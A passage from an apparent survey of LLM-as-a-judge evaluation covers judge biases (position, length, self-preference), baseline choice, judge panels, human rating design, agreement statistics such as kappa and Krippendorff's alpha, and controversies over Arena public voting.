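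The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and count a win only if the verdicts agree. This stops position from deciding the winner, but it doubles the number of judge calls and produces a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order. Awuni and colleagues point out that any real preference in those pairs is lost. Choosing the order at random requires no extra calls and keeps the bias from favoring any one model, but the individual verdicts are still unreliable. JudgeArena can run both orders, but Lushtaku and colleagues used only one in their comparison of eight open models.

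Letting the judge answer "equal" made its verdicts in the two orders disagree more often in six of Zarei and colleagues' eight settings. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rate rose from 53% to 70%.

The judges did better when they assessed four criteria separately, wrote an analysis of the summaries before choosing, and could answer "equal". This cut disagreement by 44–65% compared with judging the same criteria without the analysis or the "equal" option. But the judges called the summaries equal in both orders on 51–67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner on only 9–29%. The researchers didn't check whether people would also consider those summaries equal.

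Another approach is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *DIAL* (2026) describes how the Bradley-Terry model can include an order effect. In its simplest form, this adds one term, *d*, for the advantage of coming first:

P(A beats B, with A shown first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + d)))

This method uses every verdict, including the reversed ones. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) corrects for several judge biases in a similar way and argues that collecting more comparisons can't remove a bias that the statistical model leaves out. However, using a single value of *d* for each judge assumes that the bias is the same everywhere, and DeepSeek-V3.1's results show that it can change direction with the prompt layout.

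### Length bias

LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers. People often do too, so judges may learn this from human preferences in their training data. In Zarei and colleagues' first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and winning summaries averaged 13 or 14 words longer than losing ones.

The researchers then set each summary's target length at 10% of the article's length. Models are bad at hitting a word count, and GLM-4.5-Air came within 10% of the target in only 7% of its first drafts. So a program counted the words and sent each summary back until it was close enough to the target. The longer summary then won only 57% of the time.

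This drop shows that length affected the verdicts, but it doesn't show that the earlier verdicts were wrong. A longer summary can cover more of the article, and shortening it removes useful facts as well as padding. The test also no longer measures the answers users would normally get.

AlpacaEval adjusts the win rate, rather than the answers, to estimate what it would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. Arena-Hard 2.0 also adjusts for formatting. Neither adjustment separates useful detail from padding. Tests that add useless text to an answer can do so, and they show that stronger judges are harder to mislead but can still be misled.

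### Self-preference

A judge may favour its own answers or those of related models. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers may actually be better.

Awuni and colleagues show how easily a study can get this wrong. They had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge answers from all four, although no model judged its own. The Qwen judge's support for Qwen was 62%, compared with an average of 46% for the other families. The other judges' support for Qwen was 54.4%, so the Qwen judge's extra support for its own family was only 7.6 points. A study that looked only at the Qwen judge's scores would have put the bias at 16 points.

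The Yi judge had the opposite problem, because it was biased but seemed not to be. It gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, about the same as it gave the others, while the other judges gave Yi only 42.1%. That is also a bias of 7.6 points. The average bias for the four families was 6.7 points, more than most of the gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten.

One proposed cause is familiarity. The judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own family, and accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. But this is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

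Some apparent self-preference is poor judging. Many studies count it as bias when a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, but a judge that couldn't answer the question may miss mistakes in any model's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues checked this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question.

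When Qwen2.5-7B's own answer to an AlpacaEval question was the worse of two, it gave that answer an average probability of 37.6% of being the better one. Subtracting the probability it gave to other models' worse answers left 4.9 percentage points. For Gemma 2 9B, the same subtraction reduced 43.5% to 22.9 points. Across the replicated studies, poor judging explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

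Some models favour other models' answers over their own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare their own answers with others of about equal quality. Eight favoured their own, nine favoured the others, and three showed little preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most strongly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 most strongly favoured those of other models. However, two other LLM judges decided which answers were equal in quality, so those judges' preferences may have affected the results.

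The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different company, but if a leaderboard includes models from every leading company, any strong judge is related to some of them. Switching judges can also change the scores for other reasons. When Yang, Hou and Yang compared judges on three pairwise datasets, a different judge was the most accurate on each.

Yang, Hu and colleagues kept the same judge but had it choose the better answer on each of five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. The answer that won on most criteria won overall. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

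### Choosing a baseline

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each model with a baseline instead of with every other model. For 22 models, this cuts the number of comparisons per question from 231 to 21. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried each of 22 models as the baseline on Arena-Hard 2.0, using five judges, and compared the resulting rankings with one based on all pairs.

The choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. The strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 questions, so those questions don't help rank the others. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, tau was 0.82 with o3 as the baseline and 0.96 with Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model. Agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking ranged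 from 0.32 with o3 as the baseline to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B.

Even with a good baseline, many questions don't help separate two models, because a question does so only if the models get different verdicts against the baseline. This happened 45% of the time with o3 and 61% with o3-mini, the best on this measure. If one model is better on 55% of the questions that separate the two, detecting this reliably takes about 617 such questions. That means about 1,010 questions in total with o3-mini (617/0.61) and about 1,370 with o3, but Arena-Hard 2.0 has only 750.

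By this measure, o3-mini was a sensible baseline for most of Arena-Hard 2.0's questions. AlpacaEval's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, is probably too weak now, since Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had a 78% win rate against it in Lushtaku and colleagues' tests. Replacing an old baseline makes the new scores more informative but not comparable with the old ones.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of models if there are three or fewer. For a leaderboard, they suggest first testing possible baselines on a small sample of questions. Ten questions were enough to identify the worst baselines.

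A ranking from one baseline also relies on transitive preferences. If A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, then A should beat B. Judges sometimes break this rule by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent such a cycle. If each of the three models wins 60% of its comparisons with the next, all three get the same rating, and Bradley-Terry predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

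Cycles seem to be rare when the judge is consistent. Zarei and colleagues found them in at most 1.7% of groups of three summaries, but they counted only groups in which swapping the order of the summaries never changed the winner. This excluded more than half of the groups in every setting. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges can be non-transitive on single questions but expect this to matter less when results are averaged over hundreds of questions.

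### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote or by averaging their scores. Verga and colleagues tested a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). It agreed with people better than GPT-4 did on three sets of factual questions and cost about a seventh as much. But Haiku alone agreed with people almost as well as the panel did on two of the sets and slightly better on the third, so the advantage over GPT-4 didn't come only from voting.

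Voting helps most when judges make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes, however. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families and used a standard formula to estimate how many independent votes they were worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

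Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. On MNLI, where judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, *r* was 0.391. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

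| Dataset | Accuracy of the nine-judge panel | Accuracy of the best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel, because finding the best judge requires the correct answers, and a team without them might pick a worse judge. But other studies also find little benefit from voting. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no panel that used the median score was clearly better than the best judge on any of seven datasets.

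Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. In Kohli's study, the average correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two judges from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking one judge repeatedly also helps little. For the smallest judge that Yang, Hou and Yang tested, taking the majority of five votes raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

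Panels are more useful against biases that differ between judges, such as self-preference. When Verga and colleagues compared judges' scores for a range of models with human scores, the panel's errors varied less from model to model than any single judge's. The standard deviation of its errors was 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. The choice of members still matters. In Awuni and colleagues' study, changing the make-up of a panel balanced across model families changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

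A panel can also show which verdicts need checking. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. An evaluator who can collect only a few human ratings could start with the disputed items, but should also include some unanimous ones to catch mistakes that all the judges share.

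## How human ratings are collected and how consistent they are

A team that uses people to score answers or to check an LLM judge has to decide who the raters are, how many rate each answer and what instructions they get. Two careful teams can choose differently and end up with different labels for the same answers.

### Designing the task

Suppose a team can afford 300 ratings. One person could rate each of 300 answers, or three people could rate each of 100. With *n* answers and *k* raters per answer, the squared standard error of a model's average score is roughly

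variance between answers / n + variance between raters / (n × k)

Since *n* × *k* is 300 in both plans, only the first term changes, and it is three times as large with 100 answers as with 300. If both variances are 1, the standard error is 0.08 with 300 answers and 0.12 with 100, so collecting one rating per answer is usually better for estimating an average.

Several ratings per answer make sense when each label has to be right, as in a calibration set (the small sample that both people and an LLM judge label). As with panels of LLM judges, a majority vote corrects some individual mistakes if the raters don't all make the same ones. A team also needs two ratings on at least some answers to measure how well its raters agree. A common compromise is to collect one rating for most answers and two or three for a random subset.

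Written guidelines define each label and show borderline cases. Guidelines for accuracy might specify whether one wrong date in a page of correct facts makes an answer inaccurate, and whether raters should look facts up. Teams often have two people label a small batch, discuss where they differ and revise the guidelines. The team then needs a new batch to measure agreement, because the raters have already resolved their differences on the first one.

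When people score answers directly, a strict rater's 3 may mean the same as a generous rater's 4. Pairwise comparison mostly avoids this problem because each rater applies the same standards to both answers. However, a pairwise vote doesn't show whether either answer is good enough to use.

Raters also need to know what to do when two answers seem equally good. If they can't record a tie, they have to pick one, and some will choose by length or layout. Allowing ties means the analyst has to decide how to count them. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of French public votes, drops ties, leaving 137,293 votes with a winner. That suits a study of what makes an answer win, but a ranking that drops ties loses evidence that two models are close.

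### Experts, paid crowds and public voters

| | Expert panel | Paid crowd | Public voting site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates | people trained in the subject | workers hired through a platform or labelling company | anyone who visits |
| Who chooses the prompts | the team | the team | the voter |
| Guidelines | detailed | detailed, with test questions | few or none |
| Ratings per answer or pair | often several | often several | usually one |
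| Main weakness | slow and expensive | some workers rush or ask a chatbot | no check on whether voters are right |

Experts matter most when a mistake is hard to see, as with the faulty coding tests that OpenAI had five or six engineers review. With paid crowds, teams can mix in questions with known answers and drop workers who fail them. This catches people who click at random, but probably not those who paste the task into a chatbot, whose labels aren't human. Mercor, one of the companies that sell paid labelling, passed $1 billion in annualized revenue in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

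The best-known public voting site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Like the French government's compar:IA, it reveals the two models' names only after the visitor votes. The Ministry of Culture runs compar:IA with the state's digital directorate, mainly to collect French-language data, because most public data on human preferences is in English. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the site had over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, about 89% of them in French. The site encourages people to vote by telling them that the data will help improve future models.

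Public voting has an advantage over the other methods because voters write the prompts themselves and know what they wanted. But almost every vote is on a new prompt, so the votes alone can't be used to measure how often two people would agree on the same pair of responses.

Models aren't always paired at random. In the data behind *What Wins a Vote?*, 72% of the votes with a winner came from random pairs and 19% from pairs the user had picked. Users who pick the pair know which two models are being compared, and may be able to guess which is which from the style of the answers.

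### What public votes measure

The most common criticism of public voting is that voters don't check facts. Surge AI, a labelling company, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

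If the 500 votes included no ties, a coin flip would have disagreed with about half of them. Zheng and colleagues' expert raters agreed with each other far more often, choosing the same answer 81% of the time when ties were left out. Surge AI doesn't explain how it picked the votes, and it competes with Arena for the same customers, so the 52% disagreement rate is a poor estimate of how often voters are wrong. The examples still show that a confident wrong answer can win.

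Careless votes do less harm to a ranking when they are random than when they share a bias. Suppose careful readers would prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and half of all voters click at random. A's win rate drops to 55%, but with 10,000 votes the margin of error is about 1 point, so A still ranks ahead. If the careless half always picks the longer answer instead, and B's answers are always longer, A's win rate drops to 30%, and collecting more votes would shrink the margin of error without correcting the ranking.

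Arena uses statistical corrections for length and formatting, which Surge AI dismisses as an attempt to repair bad data. These corrections can remove some of the advantage of a long answer, but they don't measure whether the answer is true. Arena has since started to measure factuality and how well models perform as agents, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

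compar:IA drew a similar complaint when it published a ranking with Mistral Medium 3.1, a French model, in first place. aivancity, a French school of AI, objected that such a ranking measures preference and not performance. That is correct, and it applies to any vote. National loyalty is a less likely explanation for the result, because voters don't see the models' names until they have voted.

Companies can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that was customized for human preference and differed from the public release. Arena said Meta should have made this clear, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Arena then released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version and changed its rules.

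*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at Cohere and several universities, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 release. Cohere has its own models on the leaderboard. The paper argues that a company gets an inflated score if it can test many variants and publish only the best.

Part of that inflation is luck. With 3,000 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of an Elo rating is about 6 points. The luckiest of 27 identical variants would be rated about 13 points too high, which corresponds to a 52% win rate against an equal. Arena gives a similar estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests, and notes that the advantage shrinks as new votes come in. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after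 its release.

New votes remove the effect of luck but not of tuning, because the variants differ and voters may have preferred the winning one for its style. Arena considers this selection useful because it helps companies find their best model, and any company may do it. Willison objected that Arena's first replies ignored the incentive this creates to game the ranking, and that the unpublished scores would have given the public some information about how well each company was doing.

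The two sides also disagree about data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, and that training on such data could raise a model's result on Arena-Hard by up to 112%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that Arena-Hard is a fixed test scored by an LLM judge. This reply is fair but incomplete. The experiment suggests that training on Arena's prompts helps with similar prompts, but it doesn't show how many rating points a company's model would gain from human votes.

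Arena now sells detailed results to the labs it ranks, which gives it a financial interest in keeping them as customers. The Next Web reports that this business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

### Labelling tools and suggested labels

Toolkits such as FreeEval, MetaEvaluator and Kaleidoscope include a screen where people can label answers. A good screen shows the prompt, the answer and the guidelines together, hides which model wrote the answer, and shuffles the order in pairwise comparisons. For some criteria, Kaleidoscope's reviewers label each factual claim separately, which takes longer but shows where the fault is. Some testers in the pilot wanted to label outside the tool, so Tan and colleagues added a way to export the test cases.

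Kaleidoscope's reviewers see the judge's label first. This can save effort but may produce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Tan and colleagues didn't measure how strong this effect was.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how seeing a language model's suggestions affected crowd workers on subjective labelling tasks, in an experiment with 410 workers. Workers who saw the suggestions often adopted them, which changed the overall mix of labels. They felt more confident but weren't faster. Language models scored higher when graded against these workers' labels than against labels that people had chosen without help.

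Showing reviewers a judge's labels can inflate the measured agreement between them. Suppose a judge and an unaided reviewer agree on 70% of answers. If the reviewer sees the judge's labels and adopts them on a third of the remaining answers, measured agreement rises to 80%, though the judge is no better than before. A team can detect this by hiding the labels on a random share of the answers and comparing agreement with and without them. It could also reveal the judge's label only after the reviewer has chosen, and ask for a second look where the two differ.

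### Measuring agreement between raters

Plain percentage agreement is hard to interpret, because two raters who both call nearly everything good will agree often without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. The table shows two pairs of raters who each agree on 80 of 100 answers:

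| | Each rater calls 50% good | Each rater calls 80% good |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "good" | 40 | 70 |
| Both choose "bad" | 40 | 10 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| p_o | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| p_e | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 |
| κ | 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 | 0.12/0.32 = 0.375 |

The lower kappa in the right-hand column reflects real disagreement about which answers are bad. Each rater there calls 20 answers bad, but the two agree on only 10, whereas the raters in the left-hand column each call 50 bad and agree on 40. The right-hand pair is therefore much less reliable for a team that mainly wants to find bad answers.

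Kappa can also be low when raters agree on most answers, if nearly all the answers get the same label. If two raters each call 95 of 100 answers good and never call the same answer bad, they agree on 90 answers, but kappa is −0.05. With so few bad labels, a couple of different choices would change kappa a great deal. Publishing the percentage agreement, the count of each label and a confidence interval alongside kappa therefore helps. For the two pairs in the table, the intervals are roughly 0.44 to 0.76 and 0.13 to 0.62, so 100 answers aren't enough to be sure that the pairs really differ.

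Cohen's kappa is for two raters who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more raters, with missing ratings and with numerical grades:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. For the two pairs in the table, alpha is 0.60 and 0.38, almost the same as kappa. Alpha and kappa differ when the ratings are grades, because alpha can count two close grades as a small disagreement. Suppose one rater gives five answers the grades 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a more generous rater gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. If the grades are treated only as labels, the raters agree on one answer in five, and alpha is 0.08. If disagreement is the squared difference between grades, alpha is 0.80.

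Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the measure, advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. These limits are conventions, and many evaluations fall short of them. Agreement between Tan and colleagues' two annotators, who labelled answers as specific or generic, also fell short.

A low agreement score doesn't show why raters disagreed. Careless raters will often label the same answer differently when they see it again a week later. If the guidelines are vague, raters will usually give different reasons for their labels, and clearer wording should help. But sometimes careful raters with good guidelines still disagree because more than one label is defensible. In those cases, a majority vote hides the disagreement without resolving it.

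### When more than one label is defensible

Even a single rater may think two labels are reasonable for the same item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can arise because the rater lacks context, such as who wrote a comment and to whom, or because the guidelines don't fully define a word like "toxic".

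Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which the rater has to pick one label. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every label that could reasonably apply. Forced choice loses information because a rater who finds more than one label reasonable can record only one of them.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Pick "toxic" under forced choice | Include "toxic" in a response set |
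|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Comment 2 | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

The forced-choice results are identical, but a moderator who removes anything that at least half of raters could consider toxic would remove only the first comment. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of forced-choice labels alone can recover the response sets, unless the instructions specify how raters should answer when several labels fit. The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. In pairwise comparison, a clearly defined tie option serves the same purpose.

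This affects the choice of judge because people and models may pick different labels when more than one is reasonable. A person and an LLM judge could both accept "toxic" and "not toxic" for the same text, yet pick different ones when forced to choose, which counts as an error by the judge. Another judge may pick the same labels as people under forced choice but differ considerably from them on which labels are acceptable.

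Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with nine commercial models as judges. They selected a judge by its agreement with people's forced-choice labels, then checked how well it filtered out bad outputs and estimated how common they were. Judges selected this way performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets.

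In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight judges, their ranking could change greatly with the method of comparison. On toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with forced-choice labels, and Mistral Small came seventh. When the researchers compared filtering decisions based on response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions matched people's 30% less well. But on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a standard kappa comparison picked the judge that was also best at the practical task.

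However, the toxicity result depends on modelled response sets, because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices. The researchers varied the assumed chance that someone who had picked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", and Mistral Small came out ahead only when this chance was about 30% or more. They considered 30% plausible because it was 32% for Claude and 44% for Mistral Small, which they could ask directly. But it was between 4% and 11% for three other judges, and there is no strong reason to expect people to resemble Claude and Mistral Small. The experiments show that forced choice can pick the wrong judge, but they don't measure how often this happens.

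Estimates of how common a problem is can be even more sensitive. Raising the assumed chance from 0 to 5% doubled the share of outputs counted as toxic.

A team can replace the assumption with a small amount of data. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking people for both a forced choice and a response set on a small part of the sample, then using the relationship between the two to adjust the forced choices on the rest. In their simulations, collecting both for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. They recommend that a team with only old forced-choice labels compare the full spread of people's votes with the spread of the judge's repeated answers, instead of reducing each to a majority label. Response sets may cost more per item because raters have to consider every label.

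## Measuring how well a judge agrees with people

Evaluators compare an LLM judge with people at two levels, and a judge can do well at one and badly at the other. Item-level agreement is how often the judge and people give the same verdict on the same answer or pair of answers. System-level agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of whole models matches the human ranking.

### Single answers and whole models

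Suppose people and a judge each mark 1,000 answers from three models as good or bad. For every model, the judge mislabels 30% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones.

| Model | Good answers, according to people | Good answers, according to the judge | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 620 | 300 |
| B | 600 | 540 | 300 |
| C | 400 | 460 | 300 |

Item-level agreement is poor, with a kappa of about 0.39. But the judge still ranks the models correctly, because its errors pull every score towards 50% without changing the order. The gap between A and C shrinks from 40 points to 16, so the judge needs more answers than people do to tell the models apart. With 100 answers per model, it would put A and B in the wrong order roughly one time in ten.

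A judge can also agree with people on nearly every answer and still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose people accept 620 of one model's 1,000 answers and 600 of another's. The judge wrongly rejects 50 of the first model's good answers and makes no other mistakes. It agrees with people on 97.5% of the answers but ranks the second model first, because it accepts only 570 of the first model's answers. As with careless votes, errors that fall mainly on one model distort a ranking more than random errors do.

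*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case like the first example. It compares 13 automatic judges with people on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. One judge was a simple rule that accepted any reply containing a reference answer. Its agreement with people on single answers was only 0.64 on Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, yet its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. The best LLM judges had a pi in the high 0.80s, but some of their scores still differed from the human scores by up to 5 points out of 100. The nine models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so ranking them was fairly easy.

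Averaging ratings over many answers doesn't help if the judge and people understand the criterion differently. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human ratings of 300 responses with those of several LLM judges. For single responses, the correlation between human and judge ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each model improved agreement overall, but agreement on deference remained poor.

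### What each measure hides

| Measure | What it usually compares | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | verdicts on single answers | agreement that comes from chance or from one very common label |
| Kappa | verdicts on single answers, corrected for chance | whether the judge is too harsh or too lenient |
| Pearson correlation | scores for single answers | a judge that is always too harsh or too lenient |
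| Spearman correlation | the order of whole models | wrong verdicts on single answers, and the size of the gaps between models |

A judge's percentage agreement with people can be high even when the judge adds almost no information. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026), GPT-5.2 judged 5,360 Arena comparisons involving one version of GPT-4 and agreed with 72% of the human votes. But that version of GPT-4 had won 76% of the comparisons, so always picking it would have produced higher agreement. The correlation between GPT-5.2's choices and the votes was only 0.18, and the published figures imply a kappa of about the same size.

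Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If people grade five answers 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and a judge grades each answer one point lower, the correlation is 1. Kappa, however, is −0.25, because the judge never gives an answer the same grade as people do.

Spearman correlation uses only the order. For *n* models without tied ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

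where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If a judge swaps two neighbouring models, ρ falls to 0.5 with three models, 0.9 with five and 0.998 with twenty. A high value is also easier to get when the models are far apart in quality.

### A judge that correlates well but scores too low

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) argue that correlation alone is not enough to choose a judge. Their example is a judge that scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45.

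They devised a two-step test to catch such judges and ran it on 54 models. Three trained experts had graded each of 1,994 answers against a reference answer, giving 0, 0.5 or 1.

1. The judge's scores must have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average scores.
2. The judge's average kappa with the three experts must be similar to the experts' kappa with each other.

For the second step, the researchers compute

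z = (judge's kappa − average kappa between experts) / standard deviation of kappa between experts

A judge with a *z* between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like". One with a *z* above 1 is "super-consistent", meaning it agrees with the experts more than they usually agree with each other. Han and colleagues note that such a judge may be more reliable than a single expert, or it may miss subtleties that experts disagree about.

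Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the first step, which tested correlation, and 27 passed both steps. Of those 27, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.801, and only five judges scored higher. Mixtral-8x22B, an open model, had the highest kappa, at 0.813. GPT-4o passed the first step with a correlation of 0.818 but failed the second with a kappa of 0.728.

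The results support the second step less strongly than the example does. The 27 judges that passed both steps are the 27 with the highest correlations, so raising the first threshold from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same ones. The judge that scores 0.3 points too low is hypothetical, and none of the 54 behaved like it. This may be because a three-point scale and a reference answer make it hard for a judge to consistently score too low.

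The *z*-scores are also hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o have almost the same kappa, so the formula should give them nearly equal *z*-scores. Their scores are instead −2.73 and −1.55, apparently because the researchers recalculated the human average for each judge. The standard deviation is uncertain too, because three experts form only three pairs.

Some judges are consistently harsher than others, though. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots break rules against behavior such as flattering users or inventing a personal life. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same replies from 26 models and ranked the models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.96. But GPT-5.4 found more violations than Claude for every model, by 2 to 13 percentage points. It flagged 79% of replies for tactics that prolong a conversation,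 while Claude flagged 49%. A company could use any of the three judges to compare models, but if it set a fixed limit such as "under 20% violations", it would also have to specify the judge.

### Agreement with Arena votes

Judges agree much less with public votes than with trained experts. Lushtaku and colleagues tested judges in JudgeArena on English battles between 20 of the most frequently compared models on Arena. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for kappa are about ±0.03.

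| Judge | Kappa with voters | Spearman correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.17 | 0.72 (0.36–0.91) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.17 | 0.73 (0.37–0.91) |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.15 | 0.69 (0.29–0.92) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.14 | 0.67 (0.28–0.87) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.13 | 0.78 (0.47–0.92) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.12 | 0.75 (0.41–0.93) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.11 | 0.75 (0.39–0.91) |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 0.08 | 0.48 (0.03–0.80) |

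All but the last are general models that get their instructions in a prompt, while Skywork-Critic-70B was trained specifically as a judge. If there were only two verdicts and they were equally common, a kappa of 0.17 would mean agreement on about 58% of battles, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

The Spearman correlations look much better, but their intervals are too wide to show which prompted judge ranks models best. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the highest correlation but one of the lower kappas. Among the three Qwen judges, kappa rises with size, but the smallest judge has the highest Spearman correlation. Their kappa intervals also overlap, so the rise with size is only suggestive.

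Lushtaku and colleagues relabelled 200 items in French and English themselves, and their agreement with voters had a kappa of 0.2. The best judges reached 0.17 in English, with intervals that only just extend to 0.20, so the English results don't support the paper's claim that the judges outperform the researchers. The two tests also used different items, so the best judges seem to agree with voters about as well as the researchers did.

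For other languages, Lushtaku and colleagues tested three open judges on 100 to 200 battles each. Gemma 4 31B did better than Qwen3.5 27B in most languages. JudgeArena excludes three languages by default because their confidence intervals for kappa included zero. This rule is cautious, and excluding a language doesn't prove that judges fail in it. With 100 battles, a kappa of 0.15 would have an interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.34, so a language could easily be excluded even if a judge works as well in it as in English. Lushtaku and colleagues also warn that higher agreement doesn't show that a language is easier to judge, since its voters may read more carefully or ask easier questions.

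GPT-5.2 did better on an older set of Arena votes. Xu and Sun left out ties and found that it agreed with 68% of the remaining 39,716 votes, or a kappa of about 0.37 if the two positions won equally often. GPT-5.2 may be a better judge than the models in JudgeArena's test, but its task was also easier, because the older data covers 70 models that varied widely in quality, while JudgeArena used 20 stronger, more evenly matched models.

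The choice of judge can change a ranking considerably. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on about 4,000 battles between nine systems. The median kappa was 0.22. Two judges ordered 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from people, two others 6, and the last 15. Two cheap models, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite, agreed with people more than the larger Claude Opus and Sonnet did.

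With only nine systems, even these large differences between rankings can't show whether a judge is biased towards some systems or just inaccurate. When the researchers simulated judges with the same agreement rates but random errors, every real judge's ranking was within the range of the simulated ones.

### Agreement on tasks with clearer criteria

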